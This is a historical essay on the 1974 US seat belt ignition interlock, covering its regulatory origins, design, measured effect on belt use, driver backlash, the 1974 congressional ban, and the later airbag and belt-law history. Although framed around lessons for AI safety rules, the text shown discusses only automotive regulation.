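# The 1974 seat belt interlock and its lessons for AI safety rules

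## What was the seat belt interlock, and why did regulators adopt it?

The seat belt interlock was an electrical device that kept a car from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Carmakers installed it in most 1974 model-year cars built for the American market, under a rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets vehicle safety standards. Belt use rose, but many drivers were furious, and in October 1974, about 14 months after the rule took effect, Congress told the agency to end the requirement.

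NHTSA had rejected the interlock in 1970 and doubted that it would solve the problem, but adopted it as part of a bargain about airbags. These origins complicate the episode's appeal as a warning to people drafting AI safety rules. It looks like a plain case of public anger defeating a paternalistic rule, meaning one that limits people's choices mainly to protect them from harming themselves.

### Belts that few people wore

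Standard 208, the federal rule on protecting car occupants in a crash, had required seat belts in new cars since 1968, but few people used them. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which auto insurers fund, discreetly observed more than 4,000 drivers of 1968–1971 cars. They found that 16 percent wore lap belts in large metropolitan areas and 9 percent did in small cities. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history of airbag regulation, reports the count. Albaum had sat on the Institute's board and does not claim to be neutral, but his account of the White House's role relies on archived memos and sworn testimony.

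Seat belts worked. Volvo had studied 28,000 crashes in Sweden and found no deaths at speeds under 60 mph among people wearing its lap-and-shoulder belts, while unbelted people had died at speeds as low as 12 mph. Although Volvo was studying its own product, nobody in the American dispute seriously contested that belts worked. They argued about what to do about the large majority of people who didn't wear them.

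NHTSA responded by turning from active restraints, which protect only people who do something (usually fasten a belt), to passive restraints, which protect people who do nothing beyond what driving the car already requires. These definitions appear in the Sixth Circuit's *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court ruling on Standard 208. The leading passive restraint was the airbag. When a sensor detects a crash, the bag inflates in front of the occupant and then deflates, all in under half a second.

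William Haddon, the agency's first head, came from public health. He compared the protection he wanted to pasteurized milk and chlorinated water, which protect people without requiring them to do anything. Douglas Toms, who ran the agency from the end of 1969, told a symposium in 1970 that he wanted to protect "that 80 per cent of the population who won't do anything". For that reason, he opposed even an airbag that needed a fastened belt to work properly.

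An interlock did not fit this plan. The belt would still be an active restraint that drivers had to buckle themselves, and those who didn't would be unable to start the car. Seat belt manufacturers proposed an interlock in June 1970, and Ford said in August that it was developing its own. NHTSA rejected ignition interlocks that September, saying they were inconvenient and could cause safety problems of their own.

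### How a passive restraint rule produced the interlock

On March 10, 1971, NHTSA issued what it hoped was a final rule. From August 15, 1973, every new passenger car would have to protect its front-seat occupants passively in a 30 mph head-on crash. From August 15, 1975, the protection would have to cover every seat and every type of crash, including rollovers.

The carmakers opposed the rule. Chrysler said it could not meet the deadlines and did not know when it could. Ford, Chrysler and American Motors asked the Sixth Circuit to overturn the rule. General Motors, whose president liked airbags and disliked belts, objected mostly to the crash tests.

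In an advertisement in the *Washington Post* on June 21, 1971, Ford argued that airbags were no more effective than belts that people wore, that it could not properly test airbags across all its models by August 1973, and that they would cost $100 for the front seat alone. Ford said it was looking at cheaper systems, including one that would keep the car from starting until the belts were buckled. NHTSA replied within three days that airbags were safer than belts and would cost half as much as Ford claimed.

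Ford's argument depended on people wearing their belts, since a belt can compete with an airbag only if it is worn. Anyone defending belts against airbags therefore needed a way to make people buckle up. The two options were the interlock and laws requiring belt use, but no American state had passed such a law, and Toms had said he did not think any would.

On April 27, 1971, before the advertisement ran, Ford's chairman, Henry Ford II, and its president, Lee Iacocca, met President Nixon in the Oval Office. Henry Ford complained about pollution controls, and Iacocca about the cost of safety rules, especially those on airbags. Nixon said he would see what he could do. John Ehrlichman, his domestic affairs assistant, testified in 1994 that Nixon later told him to order Transportation Secretary John Volpe to stop the airbag regulations.

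Volpe insisted on hearing the order from the President himself and wrote to him by hand that it was a serious mistake. He then went to see Nixon, who told him that the decision stood. This account comes from testimony given 23 years later, which would be weak evidence on its own, but a memo from the time also supports it. On August 9, 1971, another presidential assistant, Peter Flanigan, reminded Nixon that he and Ehrlichman had told Volpe to take no action making airbags mandatory. They had also asked Volpe to keep Toms from discussing airbags in public.

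A negotiation followed, and Volpe described each side's aims in a memo of August 31. Ford and Chrysler wanted permission to use belts for some years longer. They expected to prove in that time that belts with interlocks saved as many lives as passive restraints, which would end the airbag requirement. Volpe's department thought belts would not solve the problem, even with interlocks. But a delay would give the industry time to build a production line for airbags, and Volpe hoped it would also make the lawsuits pointless.

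Nixon agreed to make passive restraints mandatory from the 1977 models, and Volpe persuaded him to move the date up to 1976. Flanigan reported that the carmakers found the deal "entirely acceptable" but would say publicly, for political purposes, that they had wanted a later date.

NHTSA published the result on October 1, 1971. Histories often call this the interlock rule, but it was a proposal, and the agency adopted it on February 24, 1972. It put off mandatory passive restraints until August 15, 1975. For the two years before that, a carmaker could choose among three ways to comply:

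- passive protection for every seat in every type of crash;
- passive protection for the front seats in a head-on crash, with lap belts everywhere;
- seat belts with an ignition interlock in front, and ordinary belts in the back.

So the interlock was formally an option. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2013), published in the Federal Register, still describes it as an added "compliance option", an interim measure until acceptable automatic systems became available. Toms later explained it as a way to grant the industry its delay while doing something that seemed likely to raise belt use. When the agency proposed the interlock, there was no research on whether it would.

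Albaum finds no direct evidence that the White House suggested the interlock itself, and neither Ford executive mentions it in the legible part of the transcript of the Oval Office tape. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, and Representative John Moss of California both said the idea came from the White House, claiming that Ford's visit to Nixon had led Ehrlichman to order NHTSA to accept the device. Nader cited an interview with Toms as confirmation, but Albaum points out that the words Nader quoted concern only the delay.

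That last point is weaker than it sounds, because the transcript is poor and marks many of Nixon's remarks on the subject as unintelligible. Still, a simpler explanation is that the idea was already available when the bargaining started. Ford had been urging the interlock on NHTSA since 1970, as had Peugeot, Renault, the American Safety Belt Council and a Japanese company. The Sixth Circuit gave much the same account in *Ford Motor Company v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1973), saying that NHTSA had adopted the interlock at the request of Ford and other manufacturers, as an alternative to introducing passive restraints too early. Nixon's order forced the delay, and NHTSA most likely got the interlock in exchange.

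A court ruling then left carmakers with much less choice about using the interlock. In December 1972 the Sixth Circuit ruled on their challenge to the passive restraint rule and sided with NHTSA on nearly every point. The judges held that the agency could demand technology that did not exist yet, and that it had the discretion to prefer passive restraints to belts, given how few people buckled up. But they rejected the specification for the crash test dummy. The dummy's neck could be stiff or floppy and still meet the specification, so two laboratories could test the same car and get different results. NHTSA had to specify a better dummy and then allow a reasonable time before requiring passive restraints.

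Without a valid crash-test dummy, nobody could certify a passive system. The Sixth Circuit noted in February 1973 that its earlier decision had indefinitely postponed every option for August 1973 except the interlock. Ford had asked the court to send the interlock rule back to the agency too, but only because the rule applied the same defective crash test to the front belts. The court removed the crash test from the rule and kept the interlock and the August date.

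A retrospective in The Detroit Bureau, an automotive news site, says NHTSA mandated the interlock with only six months' notice. The industry had eighteen months from the rule's adoption in February 1972, but only about six from the court decision that left the interlock as the only way to comply, which may explain the claim.

NHTSA chose a new crash-test dummy on August 1, 1973, two weeks before the deadline. General Motors then said it would offer airbags on Cadillacs and some Buicks and Oldsmobiles, and planned to install them in 50,000 cars of the 1974 model year. American manufacturers sold well over nine million cars in 1973, so nearly everyone who bought a new 1974 car got one with an interlock.

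### How the 1974 system worked

The car would start only if the driver sat down first and then buckled her seat belt. A switch in the seat registered her weight, and a sensor on the belt registered when she pulled it out and latched it. A small logic unit checked that the belt signal had come after the seat signal. If she had not buckled the belt, or had buckled it before sitting down, the starter did not work when she turned the key. A passenger in the front right seat had to follow the same sequence before the car would start.

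The rule forbade the system to stop a running engine. A driver who unbuckled on the road got a warning light and a noise. NHTSA also let a driver who stalled or switched off the engine restart it within three minutes without satisfying the interlock again. A switch under the hood bypassed the interlock for a single start, so that nobody could leave the bypass on.

The interlock required drivers to sit down before buckling because the earlier reminder system had been easy to cheat. Since January 1972, cars without passive restraints had carried a light and buzzer that came on for at least a minute if the car was in gear and someone in front was unbelted, but the car would still start. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) recounts that a driver could permanently silence the buzzer by fastening the belt once and tucking it behind the seat, or by knotting it so that it could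 not slide back into its retractor. Neither trick would work against an interlock that checked whether the belt moved after the driver sat down.

NHTSA had worked out the interlock's design before the buzzer became mandatory, so the dates do not fit the explanation that the agency escalated because the buzzer failed. In a letter of November 30, 1971, a month before the buzzer requirement took effect, Robert Carter of NHTSA told a member of the public that a driver would have to fasten the belt after sitting down, each time he tried to start the car (Carter 1971, *FMVSR Interpretation*).

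Drivers could still get around the interlock. The Transportation Research Board notes that pulling the belt out more than four inches had the same effect on the sensor as latching it. Roy Haeusler, Chrysler's chief engineer for automotive safety, called the interlock a reminder, not a "compeller", because a driver could buckle the belt and sit on it, as long as he did so again each time he got in. Anyone with pliers could also tamper with the wiring. NHTSA had anticipated this in its 1971 letter, which said that states could pass rules against tampering and that the agency would consider encouraging such rules once it knew how much tampering there was.

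### The warnings before launch

Ford was mostly content with the delay the industry had won. General Motors and Chrysler were also pleased about the delay, but they had opposed the interlock since NHTSA proposed it because they doubted its reliability. Volvo said there was no evidence that the interlock would get more people to buckle up than a reminder with the same sit-then-buckle logic.

In the months before launch, General Motors, Chrysler, American Motors and Fiat petitioned NHTSA to drop the requirement, warning that faulty interlocks would make customers unhappy. The National Motor Vehicle Safety Advisory Council, the agency's outside advisers, also opposed the interlock. Ford filed no objection but worried about how the press and the public would react.

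NHTSA replied that the manufacturers' concerns were speculative and that quality control was their own responsibility. It was partly right, since the companies complaining that the device would break were the ones building it, and two of them, Chrysler and American Motors, had earlier gone to court to get rid of the passive alternative. But their concerns were speculative largely because nobody had run a proper trial, and NHTSA was requiring the device in millions of cars.

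The Transportation Research Board could find only one study that the agency had paid for beforehand, a comparison of rental cars with different reminders and interlocks. Drivers of the interlock cars did not buckle up significantly more often than drivers of the cars with buzzers. About a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car, and drivers liked the more demanding systems less.

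People in the trade expected drivers to object. In June 1973 the publisher of *Automotive Fleet*, a magazine for managers of company cars, opened his column, *Ed Bobit's Publisher's Page*, with a passage from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* and told his readers that they were about to sacrifice personal freedom and pay for the privilege. Bobit (1973) predicted that fleet drivers' swearing about buzzers would be "hardly a sound" next to what managers would hear in the fall. He also warned that a driver who lifted himself off the seat to reach for his wallet might have to buckle up again before the car would start.

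## Did the interlock work, and why did Congress ban it?

The interlock roughly doubled belt use in new cars, but the gain shrank as owners learned to disable it. When Congress ended the requirement, about half the people in the front seats of 1974 cars were still buckling up, compared with roughly a quarter in 1973 cars.

### What the counts showed

NHTSA had some evidence when it proposed the interlock in October 1971. That February it had reported a test in government cars driven by federal employees, with 95 percent belt use and general acceptance. In *Effectiveness of Safety Belt Warning and Interlock Systems*, Cohen and Brown (1973) repeat the result without assessing it. The reactions of federal employees driving government cars are a poor guide to how families would react to the interlock in their own cars.

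Before the interlock's launch, Cohen and Brown compared four seat belt systems in rental cars, in a study NHTSA paid for. Between September 1972 and January 1973 they fitted Hertz, National and Avis cars in Fayetteville, North Carolina, with each system in turn. A counter in the trunk recorded each engine start and each time someone pulled the belt out. Drivers used belts on 23 percent of trips with ordinary belts and no reminder, 51 percent with the buzzer-light reminder, 49 percent with a new one-piece belt and a reminder that checked whether the driver had sat down before using the belt, and 56 percent when an interlock was added to that system.

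The interlock figure's lead over the reminders was not statistically significant, and the figure is also the least reliable of the four. It comes from only 94 interviews, collected around Christmas, with drivers who already reported using belts more in their own cars than the other groups did. Renters also have little reason to disconnect the system in a car they will soon return, even though about a third of these drivers would do so in their own.

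Robertson (1975), in *Safety belt use in automobiles with starter interlock*, used observers to record drivers' belt use at 138 sites in and around six cities, according to the Transportation Research Board. In 1974 cars, 59 percent of drivers wore a belt, compared with 28 percent in 1973 cars with the buzzer-light reminder. The remaining 41 percent of drivers in the 1974 cars were unbelted, even though the interlock was designed to keep the car from starting until the belt was fastened.

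Westefeld and Phillips, who worked for a polling company under contract to NHTSA, ran the largest study, *Safety Belt Interlock System* (1975). Their observers stood at intersections in 19 metropolitan areas, looked into stopped cars and noted the license numbers so that state motor vehicle departments could confirm the model year. From February to October 1974, they recorded 29,751 people in the front seats of 1974 cars and 8,276 in 1973 cars. On average, 67 percent of drivers in the 1974 cars wore at least a lap belt. In the 1973 cars, the monthly figure for drivers and passengers stayed between 24 and 28 percent.

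Belt use in 1974 cars, which had the interlock, fell steeply over time. Later accounts often say the interlock raised use from 28 to 67 percent, an average that hides this decline. In February 1974, 76 percent of the people in 1974 cars wore a belt, but by October only 51 percent did. *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1976) reported 43 percent in June 1975, when use in 1973 cars had fallen to 20 percent. A later NHTSA survey, reported in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, found 29 percent in 1974 cars.

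According to Albaum, Toms had said that belt use of 80 to 85 percent might justify abandoning passive restraints. Even at its peak, use with the interlock fell short of what NHTSA needed. In March 1974 the staff of Toms's successor estimated use at about 60 percent and expected it to drop as owners learned how to disconnect the device.

In Westefeld and Phillips's telephone survey of 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars, 33 percent said that someone had disabled the interlock in their car, most often by unplugging the sensor under the seat. Another 13 percent said they tricked it, typically by buckling the belt behind their backs or hooking it to the door handle. A further 23 percent would have liked to disable theirs. About a third of those said they had never got around to it, while others thought it too complicated or feared damaging the ignition.

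### Better belts or the interlock?

The 1974 cars had new belts as well as the interlock, so a comparison with 1973 cars combines the effects of both. In most older cars the shoulder strap was separate, and people left it folded overhead. In the 1974 cars it was permanently joined to the lap belt and ran from a reel that let the wearer lean forward but locked in a crash.

In Robertson's figures, use of both lap and shoulder belts rose from 7 to 48 percent of drivers, while use of the lap belt alone fell from 21 to 11 percent. If the 28 percent who already wore some kind of belt had kept buckling up, nearly all of them would have worn the shoulder strap once the belt was one piece. The belt's design could therefore account for up to about 21 points of the 41-point rise in shoulder belt use without anyone changing their habits. It cannot account for the 31-point rise in drivers wearing any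 belt, unless the new belts were so much more pleasant that they persuaded people to start wearing one.

Only 31 percent of the drivers Westefeld and Phillips surveyed called the shoulder harness comfortable, and 10 percent complained that it rubbed their neck or face. Yet 52 percent of those who had mostly gone unbelted in an older car said they wore a belt in their 1974 car.

The 1975 model year offers a better test, because the law changed partway through it and carmakers sold much the same belts with different systems attached. Westefeld and Phillips asked owners in December 1975 what their car had come with and whether they buckled up:

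| System when the car was delivered | Said they wore a belt | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| No working warning system | 24% | 311 |
| Interlock | 50% | 818 |
| Continuous light and buzzer with sit-then-buckle logic, no interlock | 70% | 326 |

Without a working warning system, the new belts did no better than the old ones in 1973 cars. More surprisingly, the persistent reminder worked better than the interlock, probably because more owners left it alone. After about ten months, 80 percent of the reminders were still intact, compared with 52 percent of the interlocks after about eleven.

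These cars were not assigned to drivers at random. A buyer who hated belts may have had the dealer disconnect everything before delivery, which would make the 24 percent too low. But observers had also seen some of the same drivers on the road, and the ranking was the same, at 31, 50 and 65 percent.

The new belts mostly turned lap-belt wearers into shoulder-belt wearers, and the logic and the warnings persuaded more people to buckle up. It is doubtful that blocking the starter increased belt use any further. In Fayetteville, belt use was seven points higher with the starter block, but that difference could have been chance. About a year after purchase, belt use seems to have been lower with the block than without it. Volvo's doubts before the launch appear to have been well founded.

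### What the extra belt use was worth

Researchers at the University of North Carolina, using police reports from 1966 to 1968, found that wearing a lap belt cut serious and fatal injuries by 43 percent. Suppose 100 people are in crashes that would kill or seriously injure them if they were unbelted. If 28 of them wear belts, the belts prevent about 12 of these casualties (28 × 0.43), leaving 88. If 59 wear belts, the belts prevent about 25, leaving 75, which is about 15 percent fewer than 88.

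If everyone had buckled up, the number would have fallen to 57, so the interlock delivered well under half of the possible gain.

The cut shrank further as drivers disabled the interlock. In February 1974, belt use was 76 percent in interlock cars and 27 percent in 1973 cars, which by the same arithmetic gives a cut of 24 percent. The October rates give 11 percent. By June 1975, belt use in interlock cars was 43 percent, which gives a cut of 7 percent if the comparison rate stays at 28 percent, or 11 percent if it is the 20 percent observed in 1973 cars that month.

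The calculation assumes that the 43 percent figure applies to the 1974 belts, which is probably too cautious, since those added a shoulder strap. It also assumes that wearing a belt doesn't make people drive more carelessly, and that the people the interlock got to buckle up were as likely to crash as everyone else. That last assumption is probably too generous, because the people who drove the most, and so were most exposed to crashes, were also the most likely to report a disabled interlock. Among those who drove 20,000 miles a year or more, 43 percent reported one, compared with 28 percent of those who drove under 10,000.

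Evidence from real crashes is thinner. Albaum cites a University of Michigan analysis of crashes in which a car had to be towed. Use of the full belt system was ten times as high in the 1974 cars as in the 1973 cars, and the new belts reduced severe injuries more than the old lap belts did. But the researchers found little reduction in severe injuries when they compared everyone in the 1974 cars with everyone in the 1973 cars. Their sample of about 5,100 people may have been too small to reveal a 15 percent difference. Still, nobody has shown directly that the interlock reduced injuries across the 1974 fleet, and estimates of the lives it saved depend on arithmetic like the example above.

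### Why drivers revolted

By October 19, 1973, two months into the rule, NHTSA had received over 400 letters about the interlock and estimated that more than 98 percent opposed it. The writers called it cumbersome and inconvenient and said it infringed individual rights. Car dealers said it was hurting sales.

People who write to a government agency are not a representative sample of drivers. Westefeld and Phillips surveyed drivers and found that 59 percent viewed the interlock unfavorably and 36 percent favorably. These figures suggest the *New York Times* exaggerated when it reported in April 1974 that new owners "almost universally disliked" the system. Even among drivers who usually wore both belts, 41 percent viewed the interlock unfavorably, so the opposition was not confined to people who refused to buckle up.

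Some of the anger was about malfunctioning interlocks, a problem the manufacturers had warned about. In the same survey, 19 percent of drivers reported a malfunction, and 9 percent said the car would not start even with the belt fastened. With millions of 1974 cars on the road, the 9 percent figure implies that this happened to several hundred thousand drivers. About half of the drivers who reported a malfunction had never had it fixed.

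The interlock could also be a nuisance when it worked as designed. The switch in the passenger seat responded to weight, so a heavy bag of groceries counted as an unbuckled passenger. Drivers had to buckle up even to warm up the engine or move the car in the driveway.

Westefeld and Phillips asked the 46 percent of surveyed drivers who had disabled or got around the interlock why they did it, and drivers could give more than one reason. Of all drivers surveyed, 12 percent cited inconvenience, 12 percent physical discomfort, 11 percent short trips or getting in and out a lot, and 8 percent feeling trapped by the belt. Only 5 percent said they were opposed on principle.

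Objection to compulsion therefore explains rather little of the disabling, but it may explain more of the letters to Congress. In their follow-up, Westefeld and Phillips wrote that many people resented the system because they felt forced to buckle up, and that some of the more active among them complained to Congress. Unplugging the interlock could end the annoyance, but a driver who thought the government had overstepped would still have a reason to write to his congressman. This is a guess, because the survey did not ask who had written letters.

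The hurried launch made the interlock's problems worse, though it is hard to say by how much. Cohen and Brown's report came out in April 1973, four months before the deadline, too late to change much. The Transportation Research Board concluded that the public was largely unprepared and that the field trials had been inadequate. In the telephone survey, 43 percent of drivers had received no instruction in using the belts. But these drivers wore their belts about as often as those whom a dealer had instructed, so better instruction would probably not have saved the rule.

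Jerry Mashaw, a legal scholar who has written on the history of auto safety regulation, compared the mail Congress received about the interlock with its mail about the Saturday Night Massacre, when Nixon had the Watergate special prosecutor fired in October 1973. His comparison is not a count of letters, but Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* reported in 1974 that the "volume and vehemence" of constituents' mail had impressed House members.

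### How Congress ended the requirement

The House took up the interlock on August 12, 1974, while debating a bill mainly about recalls and school buses. Louis Wyman, a New Hampshire Republican, offered an amendment forbidding NHTSA to require an interlock or any belt warning other than a light. The amendment also required any federal standard, starting with the 1977 models, to let carmakers choose between belts and passive restraints. Members told stories of stranded motorists and spoke about freedom of choice.

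John Moss led the opposition to Wyman's amendment to protect the airbag rule. He made little effort to save the interlock, which he blamed on Nixon's White House. Wyman replied that buyers should not have to pay an extra $200 to $300 a car for airbags, a figure he took from the carmakers. His amendment passed 339 to 49.

By then the interlock had hardly any defenders. In June the four big American carmakers, arguing against an airbag requirement, had told NHTSA that the interlock had tripled belt use. By early September the chairman of General Motors and Lee Iacocca of Ford, which had lobbied for the interlock, were calling for its removal. After the House vote, safety groups and insurers lobbied hard against the limits on passive restraints rather than for the interlock. James Gregory, who had run NHTSA since August 1973, later said that he thought the interlock had saved lives and that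 the administration had never encouraged him to withdraw it before the law passed.

Senators James Buckley of New York and Thomas Eagleton of Missouri moved to outlaw interlocks and to require hearings and congressional approval before NHTSA could mandate anything other than seat belts. The Senate passed the motion 64 to 21 on September 11, then withdrew it because its sponsors had attached it to a highway bill rather than to the Senate's version of the House bill. Buckley said the Senate had still gone on record with the vote and in effect told its negotiators to accept the House position.

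The negotiators agreed on a milder version of Wyman's text. It allowed a short buzzer, and NHTSA could still require passive restraints if it held a hearing first and Congress did not object. The Department of Transportation called this "the most favorable compromise that was attainable", according to the White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 355 Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974), the file prepared for President Ford. The National Transportation Safety Board disliked the section on belts and airbags but thought the rest of the bill outweighed the loss of safety.

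Sources differ by a day on when Ford signed the law. Albaum gives October 28, the date under which The American Presidency Project, an online archive, lists Ford's signing statement. The statute, U.S. Congress' *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974), is dated October 27, and a note attached to Ford's *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School bus Safety Amendments* (1974) gives the same date. The law therefore dates from October 27, and the statement most likely came out the next day.

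The ban limited only what NHTSA could put in a federal safety standard. Under the U.S. Code (2009), a standard could not "require or allow a manufacturer to comply" by using a belt interlock, or a buzzer that sounded outside the eight seconds after the driver turned the key. That wording did not stop a carmaker from selling an interlock as an extra, as long as it met the standard in some other way. Warning lights remained legal with no time limit. In 2012 Congress removed the limit on buzzers, but the current text, the U.S. Code's *Nonuse of safety belts* (2013), still bars NHTSA from requiring an interlock.

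The Act gave Congress 60 days to block any new passive restraint requirement by a vote of both houses. President Ford's budget office told him that the Justice Department had consistently found such vetoes unconstitutional, and advised him to sign without mentioning the issue.

The Act gave the Department of Transportation 60 days to amend Standard 208, and NHTSA did so in two. In a letter about disconnecting interlocks, NHTSA explained that the standard specified them only until October 29. Owners who already had an interlock could get rid of it. The Act prohibited dealers and repair shops from removing federally required safety equipment but made an exception for belt interlocks and buzzers.

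## What followed the ban?

NHTSA replaced the interlock with a reminder that made no measurable difference. Cars built after February 1975 had to have a warning light that came on for four to eight seconds when the driver turned on the ignition, and a chime of similar length that sounded if the driver had not buckled up. The Transportation Research Board found no evidence behind the choice of those durations.

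Westefeld and Phillips tested the new reminder in 1976, using 818 rental cars in Phoenix with six different systems. Observers at the airport checked drivers as they left. With the federal reminder, 13.1 percent of drivers wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8 percent with no reminder. Westefeld and Phillips favored adding a light that stayed on until the driver buckled up, along with the sit-then-buckle logic of the 1974 cars. The 1974 Act still let NHTSA require such a light, but the agency kept the short chime, which remains the federal minimum in 2026.

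Belt use fell from 14.1 percent of drivers between November 1977 and June 1978 to 10.9 percent in the first eleven months of 1979, according to surveys in 19 cities reported by Albaum.

### How the revolt reached the airbag

Albaum writes that the reaction to interlocks hindered airbag regulation for the next ten years, although anger about being forced to buckle up gave drivers no obvious reason to oppose airbags. The 1974 Act also let Congress review new passive restraint rules. NHTSA cited the debate over interlocks as a reason to delay a decision on the passive restraint rule it had proposed in March 1974.

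In NHTSA's estimates, the ban strengthened the case for airbags. In August 1974 the agency estimated that putting interlocks and belts in every car would prevent 7,000 deaths a year, while airbags with lap belts would prevent 15,600. In December it revised its assumptions and redid the estimate without the interlock, expecting belt use to fall to 20 percent. Belts with a simple reminder would now save 2,700 lives and airbags 11,600. The estimated benefits were 1.8 times the cost for belts and 3.2 times the cost for airbags.

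William Coleman, President Ford's Transportation Secretary, had to decide whether to require passive protection. In April 1976 James Gregory, who was about to leave NHTSA, urged him to require it for drivers starting with the 1980 models, though Gregory expected a "substantial adverse public and Congressional reaction". In his notice of a public hearing, Coleman cited the interlock ban as a sign that many people saw limits to the government's role in making individuals protect themselves.

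In December Coleman announced that airbags worked, could cost about $100 a car, and belonged to a class of devices that would prevent 12,000 deaths a year. He still refused to require them, because he believed most Americans would reject them and Congress would then overturn the rule. Instead he negotiated a trial in which Ford would build 140,000 cars with driver airbags and General Motors would have the capacity to build 300,000 cars with airbags.

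Coleman's evidence about the public was mixed. General Motors had sold only about 10,000 airbag cars in three years, although it could build 100,000 a year. But a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who tried to buy one found that dealers were discouraging customers, and the company's president later admitted that it "didn't really push" them. In an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety survey, about 80 percent of people planning to buy a new car preferred protection that required no action. The survey may have overstated demand, because the Institute was lobbying for airbags and people could say they liked a safety device without having to pay for it.

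Brock Adams, who succeeded Coleman in 1977, dropped the trial within months. In his notice reopening the question, he argued that fears of public resistance came from the interlock, which forced people to act, while passive restraints required no action. On June 30 he ordered passive restraints in large cars from September 1981 and in all new cars by September 1983.

Seven minutes after Adams finished his press conference, a congressman introduced a measure to reject the rule under Congress's new review power. 162 House members backed it, but it died in committee, and the Senate defeated its own version 65 to 31. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule in 1979 but said NHTSA had to consider public reaction. The judges gave the interlock as an example of a system so annoying that motorists disabled it.

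Three years after banning the interlock, Congress allowed a more expensive mandate. The Reagan administration canceled it in 1981, and the interlock ban contributed indirectly. Automatic belts, the cheaper kind of passive restraint, had to have a latch so that people could get out in an emergency. When NHTSA wrote that requirement in 1974, it expected an interlock and a buzzer to make people fasten the belt again. Congress then stopped the agency from requiring either, but the latch requirement stayed, so an owner could unhook an automatic belt once and leave it unhooked.

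By 1981, carmakers planned to meet the rule mostly with belts that owners could detach. NHTSA canceled the rule that year, saying it could no longer predict that these belts would raise belt use much. In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled that the cancellation was arbitrary, partly because NHTSA had not considered simply requiring airbags.

In 1984, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole required carmakers to phase in passive restraints from the 1987 models and install them in every 1990 car, unless states with two-thirds of the population passed acceptable belt laws by April 1989. The states missed that threshold. Carmakers first turned to automatic belts, which proved cumbersome and unreliable, and then to airbags.

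The interlock probably caused only a modest part of this delay. Coleman's refusal is the clearest case of its effect, because he accepted the technical evidence and feared only the public's reaction. Gregory's plan would have started with the 1980 models and Adams's rule started with the 1982 models, which suggests a delay of about two years. The later delay was due more to the carmakers' heavy losses in 1980 and Reagan's promise to relieve them of regulation.

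### From writing rules to ordering recalls

*From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017) places the interlock within NHTSA's larger shift from making rules to recalling cars. Congress created the agency in 1966 to force new safety technology on carmakers through general rules, and added the power to recall defective cars almost as an afterthought. By the mid-1980s, NHTSA had largely given up on major new rules and was concentrating on recalls, which had grown from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–1970 to more than 39 million in 1976–1980.

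Mashaw and Harfst blame a legal culture that made rules hard to issue and recalls easy. Between 1968 and 1978, NHTSA lost six of the ten court cases over its rules. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology was feasible, which was hard to supply when the rule was meant to bring the technology into use. In recall cases, judges accepted that a part was defective if it had failed often enough, even if nobody had been hurt.

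Congress also pushed regulation toward recalls. The Act that banned the interlock required free repairs for recalled cars and doubled the fines. From the mid-1970s, the White House demanded increasingly strict cost-benefit analysis of safety rules but not of recalls.

The interlock can explain only some of this. Three of the six court defeats came in 1972, before anyone had bought a car with an interlock. Recalls were already a main subject of the 1974 bill when Wyman offered his amendment. The interlock added an example of drivers complaining to Congress in large numbers and getting it to overturn a safety rule.

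Cary Coglianese, a law professor, disputes that NHTSA retreated from rulemaking. He told a congressional subcommittee in 2013 that the agency had kept issuing a substantial body of rules, and that recalls had not increased after its defeats in court. By his own count, though, the average number of final rule documents fell from 49 a year in 1967–1976 to 19 a year in the following decade.

Mashaw and Harfst reply that most of the later rules had little effect. About 98 percent of the cost that federal standards added to a 2001 car came from standards already in force for 1974 models, or from later upgrades to two of them. That supports their claim about rulemaking in general, but it weakens the case for blaming the interlock, because one of the two upgraded standards was Standard 208, which had required the interlock.

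### Why belt laws lasted

If the interlock failed because Americans would not accept being forced to buckle up, state belt laws should have failed too. For ten years, they seemed likely to. In late 1974, Congress ended its grants for states that passed such laws. NHTSA wrote to every governor in 1978 to encourage belt laws, and all 27 who had replied by December were pessimistic. In a 1984 poll, 65 percent of respondents opposed belt laws.

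In a 1978 survey by Hart Research, the public preferred automatic protection in new cars by two to one over policies that forced people to buckle up, whether through an interlock or a law with fines. This suggests that Coleman had misread the revolt, and that many people who hated the interlock would have accepted an airbag. Belt laws survived, however, even though the same survey gave reason to expect that they would fail as the interlock had.

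Dole's decision gave carmakers a reason to want belt laws, because the passive restraint requirement might end if enough states passed them. The industry paid for a large lobbying campaign in the states, and by 1992 belt laws covered 93 percent of the population. Massachusetts voters repealed their law in 1986, but the state passed another in 1994.

Belt use rose from about 14 percent in 1984 to about 75 percent in the early 2000s. The National Academies attribute most of the rise to laws combined with well-publicized enforcement. By 2022 belt use had reached 91.6 percent in front seats and 81.7 percent in rear seats, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2025).

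Belt laws were less of a burden on drivers than the interlock. Drivers could still move a car in the driveway unbuckled, and a faulty sensor could not leave them stranded. In most states, police could not stop a car only because someone was unbelted. That leniency came with lower belt use. In 2002, belt use was 69 percent in those states and 80 percent in states where police could make such stops. The laws also arrived when belts were more comfortable and more people believed in them, so a comparison with 1974 can't isolate the effect of using a law instead of a device.

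The effect of early belt laws could fade, much as the interlock's had. Ontario's law took effect in January 1976, and the Insurance Institute found that drivers' belt use rose from 23 percent in the month before the law to 75 percent in February, then fell to 51 percent by June. But police can respond to such a drop with tickets and publicity, as they did in American states in the 1990s. NHTSA had no similar way to get drivers to reconnect their interlocks.

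### Reminders return, but the interlock ban stays

In 2004 a National Academies committee, which Congress had asked to study belt technology, recommended lifting the eight-second limit. It saw no compelling need to end the ban on requiring interlocks, but suggested revisiting the question in five years.

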